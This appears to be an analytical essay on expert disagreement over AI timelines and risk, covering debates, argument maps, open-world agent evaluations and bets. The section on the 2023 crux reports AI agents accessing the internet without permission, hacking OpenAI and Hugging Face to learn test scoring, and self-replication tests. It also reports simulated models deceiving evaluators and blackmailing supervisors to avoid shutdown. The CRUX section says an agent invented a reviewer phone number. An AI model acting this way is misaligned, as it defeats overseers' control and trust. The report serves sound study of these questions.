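Erdil described a puzzle in which one of 16 files contains a password. If a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must therefore be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. AI systems opened files at random. In another puzzle, a system could win $3 by finding a password in one of ten files but had to pay $1 for every file it opened. Finding the password costs $5.50 on average, so the best choice is not to play, but the systems played.

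Barnett accepted that these failures were real but thought developers might fix them within a few years. He argued that games, language and mathematics had each looked difficult until AI systems mastered them, and that perhaps only one or two large obstacles remained. Erdil answered that this progress had depended on an enormous increase in computing power. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu said in their joint interview with Patel that training computation had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about a decade, and that AI had gained one major ability for roughly every three orders of magnitude. If computation can grow by only three or four more, AI would gain roughly one more major ability at the same rate.

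That calculation depends on what counts as a major ability. Someone who counts "reasoning" as one gets a different rate from someone who counts algebra, geometry and coding separately. Neither man had a good way to measure agency, and Erdil said he was cautious partly because it showed no clear trend.

Barnett also asked why Erdil, who had repeatedly moved his dates earlier, didn't move them all the way. The question is reasonable because forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next change. But a few moves in one direction are weak evidence of a mistake. If each move were equally likely to be earlier or later, four moves would all go in the same direction one time in eight. Erdil replied that he had been wrong about mathematics and about AI companies' revenue, but had seen no similar surprise in agency.

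Neither adopted the other's dates. Soon afterwards, despite a gap of about twenty years between their forecasts, they and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

By November 2026 Erdil had moved to Google DeepMind, and Patel brought him and Kokotajlo together to talk for more than 80 minutes. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed much more than he had thought.

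Erdil said in the opening minutes that he differs from Kokotajlo, and also from Christiano, mainly in how much he believes in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data from the outside world. Better AI systems use those resources more efficiently to build still better ones, and the loop continues long enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence supported only a 10 to 20% chance of this in the next three years.

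Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He thought progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's doubts are about the acceleration. He could accept that AI will soon do all the research and still expect a shortage of computing power or data to hold progress back.

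Kokotajlo also corrected his host, Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo said he doesn't think we will probably all be dead in a couple of years, but that misaligned AI systems will probably be in charge by then unless companies slow down substantially. The correction took less than a minute, but might have taken several posts if they had been debating by newsletter.

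Both men thought the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge. If Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a 20% chance and Kokotajlo gives it 50%, its arrival would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil by 1.6 to 1. Either outcome would therefore be only modest evidence about whose forecasts to trust next time. They agreed that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if the plan will need a treaty.

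They still disagreed about policy, since Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. A second crux was how AI systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether the generally pleasant behaviour of today's systems is good evidence of this. Someone who expects these systems to treat people kindly has much less reason to support a pause, even if they accept Kokotajlo's dates.

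In 2025, Erdil gave a date of about 2045 for an AI able to do literally everything a remote worker can do, though in the discussion with Barnett his date was closer to 2055. In November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040. That is earlier than both 2025 dates, but those dates differ so much that it is hard to tell how far his forecast moved.

Computer games show the change more clearly. In 2025 Erdil thought AI was still very far from being able to download a new game from Steam, the online store, and play it as a person would. Besiroglu said that seeing AI finish such a game would substantially change his mind about how soon AI could match people. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he shared Besiroglu's test, seeing AI pass it in 2027 shouldn't change his mind much further, because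 someone who expects a result should already have taken most of it into account.

Newsletter writers also disagreed about the software-only question that autumn, with Naam and several economists on one side and Patel on the other. Noahpinion questions whether it is the right thing to ask.

### A map of hypotheses

Argument maps let readers compare experts' arguments without bringing the experts together. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of disputed hypotheses in AI alignment, with arrows showing how some bear on others. One hypothesis is that the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals rather than a collection of separate services. Others concern whether AI's abilities will jump suddenly and whether existing machine-learning methods can be scaled up to AGI.

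Two researchers who disagree about which safety problem to work on can use the diagram to trace their disagreement back to the first question they answer differently. They may discover that their argument about a research method comes from a disagreement about sudden jumps.

The diagram contains no probabilities, so it can mislead people about how far apart they are. Someone who thinks a jump is 40% likely and someone who thinks it is 60% likely would give different answers, while people at 60% and 95% would give the same one. The diagram also shows possible disagreements without showing how many researchers hold each view. Cottier and Shah chose the hypotheses themselves, when large language models were much less important to the subject.

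### Sorting arguments from a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to make a similar map from what people had said. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. They then broke the summaries down into 1,943 conclusions and the premises supporting them. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

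The models sorted premises into five types and added premises the speakers had left unstated. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, many of whom had never met. For each pair that conflicted, they looked for claims that couldn't both be true. They called a disagreement a "root" if it didn't depend on another one, and "derivative" if resolving its root would make it disappear.

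One pair was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models found three root disagreements between them: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a serious failure, and whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt. Four other disagreements depended on the first, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about in 2021.

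The next table gives the results for existential risk, with examples of each kind of premise. The definitional shares are what remains after subtracting the other kinds' shares from the total.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block other systems' attempts to manipulate its user | 28.6% | 40.1% |
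| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence forever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The last two columns are worth comparing because guests talk about some things more than others. Facts made up well over a third of the premises but only a fifth of the root disagreements. Forecasts accounted for more than twice as many root disagreements as their share of the premises would predict. So optimists and pessimists on this podcast mostly disagreed about what AI will do and what would follow, and much less often about values.

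In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Values played a larger part in the debate about AI companions, where they accounted for a third of the disagreements. One guest pointed to measured falls in loneliness among people who talk to chatbots. Another didn't dispute the measurements, but doubted that comfort from a machine was the kind of good that mattered. That debate was small, so the larger role of values could be due to chance.

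The study also found little support for the idea that worried people rely on much longer chains of argument. Pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 supporting premises and optimistic ones 5.47. The difference is real but less than half a premise, so argument length doesn't distinguish the two sides very well, at least among these guests.

### What the podcast map leaves uncertain

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so conflicts over values may not show up in text alone. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recovered unstated premises. They add that opponents in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration had two months to reveal such conflicts, yet they too disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

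Neither reply is fully convincing. A language model that has to guess a missing premise may assign both speakers the same ordinary value, such as that extinction is bad, and then count them as agreeing. The 2023 organisers asked for probabilities, and people with very different values can agree on how likely extinction is, so a study limited to those estimates will find few moral disputes. Values should matter more when people discuss what to do. For example, when the models compared OpenAI's Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, they found that both men expected AI to eliminate jobs. Two of the pair's four root disagreements were about values, including whether people harmed by a change need urgent help if it benefits people on average.

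Human reviewers checked only the first part of the work. Two of them read 200 chains of argument, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. But the main finding comes from a later stage, in which language models decided which claims conflicted, what type each conflict was and which conflicts were roots. Reviewers would need to check a sample of those decisions too.

The large numbers can also give a false impression of precision. The models found 12,761 root disagreements about existential risk, but these came from combining just 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. When Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, causal disagreements were still overrepresented, by between 6 and 17 percentage points. Even so, one host had chosen which guests to invite.

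Finally, counting disagreements doesn't measure their importance. If two people have five causal disagreements and one about values, the one about values might decide whether they support a pause. Koçak and colleagues recorded what speakers said, which may not be what convinced them, and didn't ask how much anyone's view would change if a disagreement were resolved. Combining their method with value of information would help. The models could list candidate cruxes, and the speakers could then give probabilities for each.

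### Comparing the formats

| Exchange | Time | Audience | Did participants write down their claims? | Joint statement required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Weeks | Blog readers | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano, 2021 | Months | Readers, after the event | Yes | No |
| Lifland and Kapoor, 2025 | One online event | Live public | No | No |
| Joint essay, 2025 | Two-day workshop, then several drafts | Private until publication | Yes | Yes |
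| Erdil and Barnett, 2025 | About four hours | Podcast listeners | No | No |
| Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2026 | Over 80 minutes | Podcast listeners | No | No |

These are selected cases without controls, so we can't tell from them whether a format caused a result. The participants were willing to talk to each other, several of them appear more than once, and someone thought each exchange worth publishing. We know about the failed search at the July workshop only because its participants later mentioned it in an essay.

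The joint essay is the only exchange that required a joint statement and the only one that produced a long list of agreements, so the requirement seems to have worked. But the participants had already found at the workshop that their near-term forecasts overlapped, and Carlini started from that overlap. Opponents who agreed on less might have produced a shorter list, or given up. The requirement probably did more to settle definitions than to produce agreement, because people have to decide what "strong AGI" means before they can sign a sentence about it.

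More time didn't reliably produce a clearer crux. Erdil found one in a few minutes in 2026, but he and Kokotajlo had been reading each other for years and had discussed timelines in 2023. Strangers would probably need much longer. Time seems more useful for working out what an opponent means, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's main difficulty with written rebuttals. They prefer moderated conversations, and had taken part in eight to ten within a year. People can ask basic questions more easily when the conversation is private and they can edit it before publication.

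A live audience can draw attention away from the search for cruxes. In 2026 Yudkowsky debated an anonymous AI director for $10,000. Shapira (2026) devoted parts of the follow-up programme, *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction*, to his steampunk outfit and to viewers' comments. Those are reasonable topics for an entertainment show, but they wouldn't help either debater find a crux.

Written claims make later checking easier. In his introduction to the 2026 conversation, Patel says that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. In the conversation, Kokotajlo put the odds of automated research in 2027 at slightly better than even and called the acceleration that would follow uncertain. Anyone who relied on the introduction would score him on a more confident forecast than the one he gave.

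The clearest changes in forecasts don't correspond to any of these features. Erdil, Christiano and "AI 2027" all changed their dates between conversations, while AI was changing.

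## Whether agreed tests and real events change minds

Forecasters such as Erdil and Kokotajlo changed their predicted dates as AI systems did new things. That suggests opponents who have named a crux should look for a way to test it. But it is hard to find a test that both sides consider relevant and whose result they will interpret the same way.

### Testing AI on long, messy tasks

The CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) has run tests of this kind since 2026. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe a team of 17 researchers from universities, government, non-profits and industry, with differing expectations about AI. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, Helen Toner of CSET, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

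The team uses open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting such as the internet. They judge the agent largely by reading the log of what it did. Developers can train models on the kind of computer-graded tasks that benchmarks use, so benchmark scores may rise faster than usefulness. A benchmark can also make an agent look worse than it is, for example if a website blocks it by asking for proof that it is human. In an open-world evaluation, researchers can step in if something incidental like this blocks the agent.

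Nobody can repeat the test exactly, and a single run can't show which of two models is better, because luck may affect the result more than the difference between them does. If people help the agent, it is also hard to tell how much it achieved by itself.

Observers can also disagree about what a test was for. Carlini had Claude write a C compiler (which turns C code into something a computer can run), and the compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. But users complained that it failed on the simplest program beginners write. Kapoor and colleagues think opinions diverged because the project hadn't specified what it was measuring. It was impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for a long time, but less so as a test of whether they produce usable software.

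### An agent publishes an iPhone app

For its first test, the CRUX team asked an agent to publish an app in Apple's App Store. The app could be simple, because the team mainly wanted to know whether the agent could handle Apple's forms, certificates and human reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6, using software called OpenClaw to operate a computer, built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

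The agent made two significant errors. It couldn't find the login details it had been given for Apple's developer account, so a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, and the team noticed only later. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Most of the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had made a decision.

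An AI agent got an app through Apple's process with almost no help, which refutes any claim that this was impossible. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way. But one run can't show how often an agent would succeed, and it provides little evidence about whether AI will transform the economy in five years or fifty.

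### Agents attempt AI research

The team's next test came closer to the main dispute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the other was about detecting when a model's accuracy has dropped on unfamiliar data. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power and access to the web. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference.

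The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no signal could work. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak experiments. They kept revising the same work while their AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

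The team also repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The results were similar, although this agent used up its model budget in just over two days.

Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators had forecast what would happen:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will the original authors rate the paper at least a weak accept? | 30% (median) | No, they rejected both |
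| Will the agent take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't? | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| Will it get stuck in errors it can't resolve? | 9 of 11 expected it | No, it overcame every obstacle but one |
| Will it report results selectively? | 7 of 11 expected it | The team found no sign of this |

The collaborators were right to doubt the agents' judgement but underestimated the agents' engineering ability. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing setups.

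How much anyone should learn from the rejections depends on what they had predicted. One collaborator had given the agents a 95% chance of at least a weak accept, and two had given 10% or less. A failure favours a forecast of 10% over one of 95% by

0.90 / 0.05 = 18 to 1

but it favours a forecast of 30% over one of 50% by only

0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4 to 1

Most of the collaborators were close enough together that the result could hardly separate them.

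People can disagree about whether a result meets a criterion, even one written in advance. The collaborators gave a median 60% chance of "moderate" success, defined as answering the question in a novel and defensible way, or impressing the reviewer, without producing an acceptable paper. The agents didn't really answer either question, but their literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who also found a few minor results interesting. Someone could count that as a success or a failure.

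### What two rejections can show

Two failures in two attempts tell us very little on their own, since an agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. But both papers were far below the standard, and the same weaknesses appeared in every run. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs. The logs are much better evidence than the count, though people can interpret them differently. The collaborators themselves disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their first ideas.

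The study's design also favoured the sceptics in some ways. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, have publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. The team published the reviews, the forecasts and many of the logs so others could check its interpretation.

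People who expect rapid progress have several replies. Eleven of the twelve collaborators had said in advance that if the model failed to reach even moderate success, better software around it would or might fix the problem. The team hadn't yet tested stronger models such as Opus 5. Companies may also be able to automate most AI research without agents that can take an open question and produce a whole paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept this last possibility, but point out that Anthropic has cited Claude's growing success at open-ended work as evidence of self-improvement. That is a good answer to Anthropic, but a weaker one to a forecaster who expects AI to improve through thousands of small changes that a computer can check.

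One result could even support faster timelines. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better agents. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

METR's November results are consistent with the rejections, since its staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. This confirmation is helpful because METR reported a marked acceleration at Anthropic in the same month. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit that will gather evidence on self-improvement and on how AI spreads through society. Kirgis and colleagues have invited adversarial collaborations. Believers in fast progress would find it harder to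 dismiss a test that Kokotajlo's group helped to design, with forecasts from both sides.

### The leading crux from 2023

The best crux in the 2023 AI-risk study was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Two kinds of evidence are now relevant to this question.

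In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of controlled tests of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself and keep running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine groups at the hardest setting. Models could rent cloud computers, for example, but struggled to pass identity checks. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, the institute reported success rates of 60% on its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023, but still considered real-world success unlikely.

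Real incidents are the second kind of evidence. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their agents accessed the internet without permission and did things nobody had approved. OpenAI's agents worked in groups to hack OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, without alerting humans. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. To METR, the main purpose seemed to be finding out how a test was scored.

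TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) also mentions models that tried to deceive evaluators, or to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown, but those cases came from controlled simulations.

| Part of the question | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reaches this conclusion | The UK institute's 2025 conclusion was that models were not yet a credible threat | No |
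| Leading models | The incidents involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |
| Copy themselves | Models completed many of the necessary steps in tests | Partly |
| Acquire resources | Models rented computers in tests, and agents later broke into real companies' systems | Partly |
| Avoid deactivation | Models tried blackmail in simulations, and OpenAI's agents acted without alerting humans | Open to interpretation |
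| Outside the laboratory | Agents reached real systems, but started from tests | Partly |

On this evidence the crux has not been met, because it requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, though some of its parts have been partly met. A concerned forecaster could say that the incidents are the kind of warning the question was meant to detect. A skeptic could reply that breaking into a company is very different from surviving a determined attempt to switch the system off. People could also disagree about the word "plan", since a model could describe a workable plan without being able to carry it out.

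Even if everyone agreed that the answer was yes, the two sides would not move much closer together, because the skeptic in the study's typical pair would hardly change their estimate. The concerned participant had thought a yes about twice as likely as the skeptic had, so a yes would be only about two-to-one evidence in favour of the concerned participant's forecasting.

The researchers could learn something from this question before 2030 by showing the 22 participants an agreed summary of the incidents and asking for new forecasts. In 2023, the participants said how they expected to respond to a full yes. If skeptics now reported no change after a partial yes, that would be consistent with what most of them said then. If concerned participants had become far more worried than they had expected to be after a full yes, either they had learned something from the incidents that the question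 didn't cover, or their conditional forecasts had been poor.

### Who changed their mind, and why

Several well-known forecasters have changed their published views since the start of 2025:

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, during 2025 | Median of 2027 | Median of 2030 | Events and a better forecasting model |
| Kokotajlo, during 2026 | Median of 2030 | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic, among others |
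| Cotra, early 2026 | Median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year | Much longer than 24 hours | A model had already reached about 12 hours |
| Erdil, 2025 to 2026 | Full automation around 2045 to 2055 | Around 2040 | Unclear, though he now expects AI to use computers well much sooner |

The rows use different milestones, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable. But Kokotajlo moved his forecast later and then earlier within two years, as one would hope of someone who responds to evidence in both directions. All the clear reasons in the table are measurements, events or better models. None is an opponent's argument from a debate, although forecasters may not remember or mention every argument that influenced them.

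Fewer people have publicly changed their estimates of risk. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira interviewed Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who thinks technical alignment work is going better than expected, which is a reason to worry less. But the 25% alone doesn't show how much Turner's estimate has changed. He left Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, so his resignation shouldn't count as a change of mind about extinction.

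Laboratory leaders may also change their public positions without changing their estimates of the risk. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to TPR, his resignation helped prompt Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. But Amodei's estimate of the risk was already high, so he could have supported a slowdown without raising it. Others were unmoved, including Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia and became a leading opponent of slowing down.

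Readers can also easily confuse a change of mind with a claim that other people should change theirs. Williams argues that the forecasting record on AI's abilities favours those who expected rapid progress, and that sceptics have to accept that those forecasters might be right. He also reports that a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that others have verified the proof. Yet he remains broadly sympathetic to scepticism about how quickly AI will transform the world. His essay is good evidence of what a careful sceptic now accepts, but it doesn't show that the proof changed anyone's timeline.

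### What bets reveal

A bet makes two people agree on wording and a deadline, and the stakes show something about their confidence. Someone who risks an amount a to win an amount b expects to come out ahead only if their probability of winning is above

a / (a + b)

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks included writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if success is more than about 91% likely. Marcus comes out ahead at any probability below that, so the bet is much stronger evidence of Brundage's view than of Marcus's. But Brundage may be less confident than the odds imply, since he might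 be happy to give to charity or to draw attention to the question.

Bets about catastrophe are harder to arrange because nobody can collect after the end of the world. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. For Yudkowsky this resembles a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone who needed the money might accept those terms without believing that AI will end the world.

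Another of Caplan's bets did seem to change his mind. In January 2023, after ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his economics exams, he bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on the first exam within about three months. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. He was probably persuaded because he had written the exam, graded the answers and publicly predicted a different result. But he changed his mind about what AI could do, which is much easier to test than whether it will be safe.

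### Why an answer may not end the dispute

People can still dispute a question's wording after the answer is known. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. If a summary can change a question's meaning, opponents who agreed on the wording may later remember it differently.

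People may also decide after seeing a result that the test was too easy. Sometimes this is just changing the standard to avoid conceding, but it can be reasonable when developers have trained models on the same kind of task, as Kapoor and colleagues say of many benchmarks. A sceptic could show that the objection is sincere by saying before the result which kinds of success wouldn't count, and naming a harder test that would.

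Sometimes an event fits both views. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many people found it disappointing and became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor. The two responded in AI as Normal Technology that anyone who moved towards their thesis for this reason might not have understood it. Their argument is mainly about how quickly organisations can change, so a single model, whether weak or brilliant, is little evidence for or against it. This is consistent, but it means few events in the next couple of years could count strongly against them, even though they accept that strong AGI within ten years would.

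The most serious problem is that an answer may arrive too late to be useful. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) estimates the risk of extinction at 50%. He says the number isn't meant to be precise and reflects how many fundamental debates remain unresolved. He expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

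If he is right about the timing, the standard measure of a good crux is incomplete. Suppose governments must decide by 2029 whether to pause. A question that would halve the disagreement can't help with that decision if it can't be answered before 2031, so one that would close only 5% of the gap but can be answered in 2027 is worth more.

An opponent could object that if nobody can know in time whether AI is dangerous, as Irving argues, then nobody can know whether a pause would needlessly delay new medicines either. Irving's best reply is that people can restart research after an unnecessary pause but can't reverse extinction. That reply is strong if the pause would be short and every leading developer would observe it, but weaker if some would continue in secret.

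The value of a pause also depends on which questions remain open. Researchers can study deception or resistance to shutdown in today's systems, and Turner's optimism suggests that such work can change an expert's view before the final answer is known. A pause would give researchers more time for this work, but it would delay answers to questions that people can answer only by building a more capable system.
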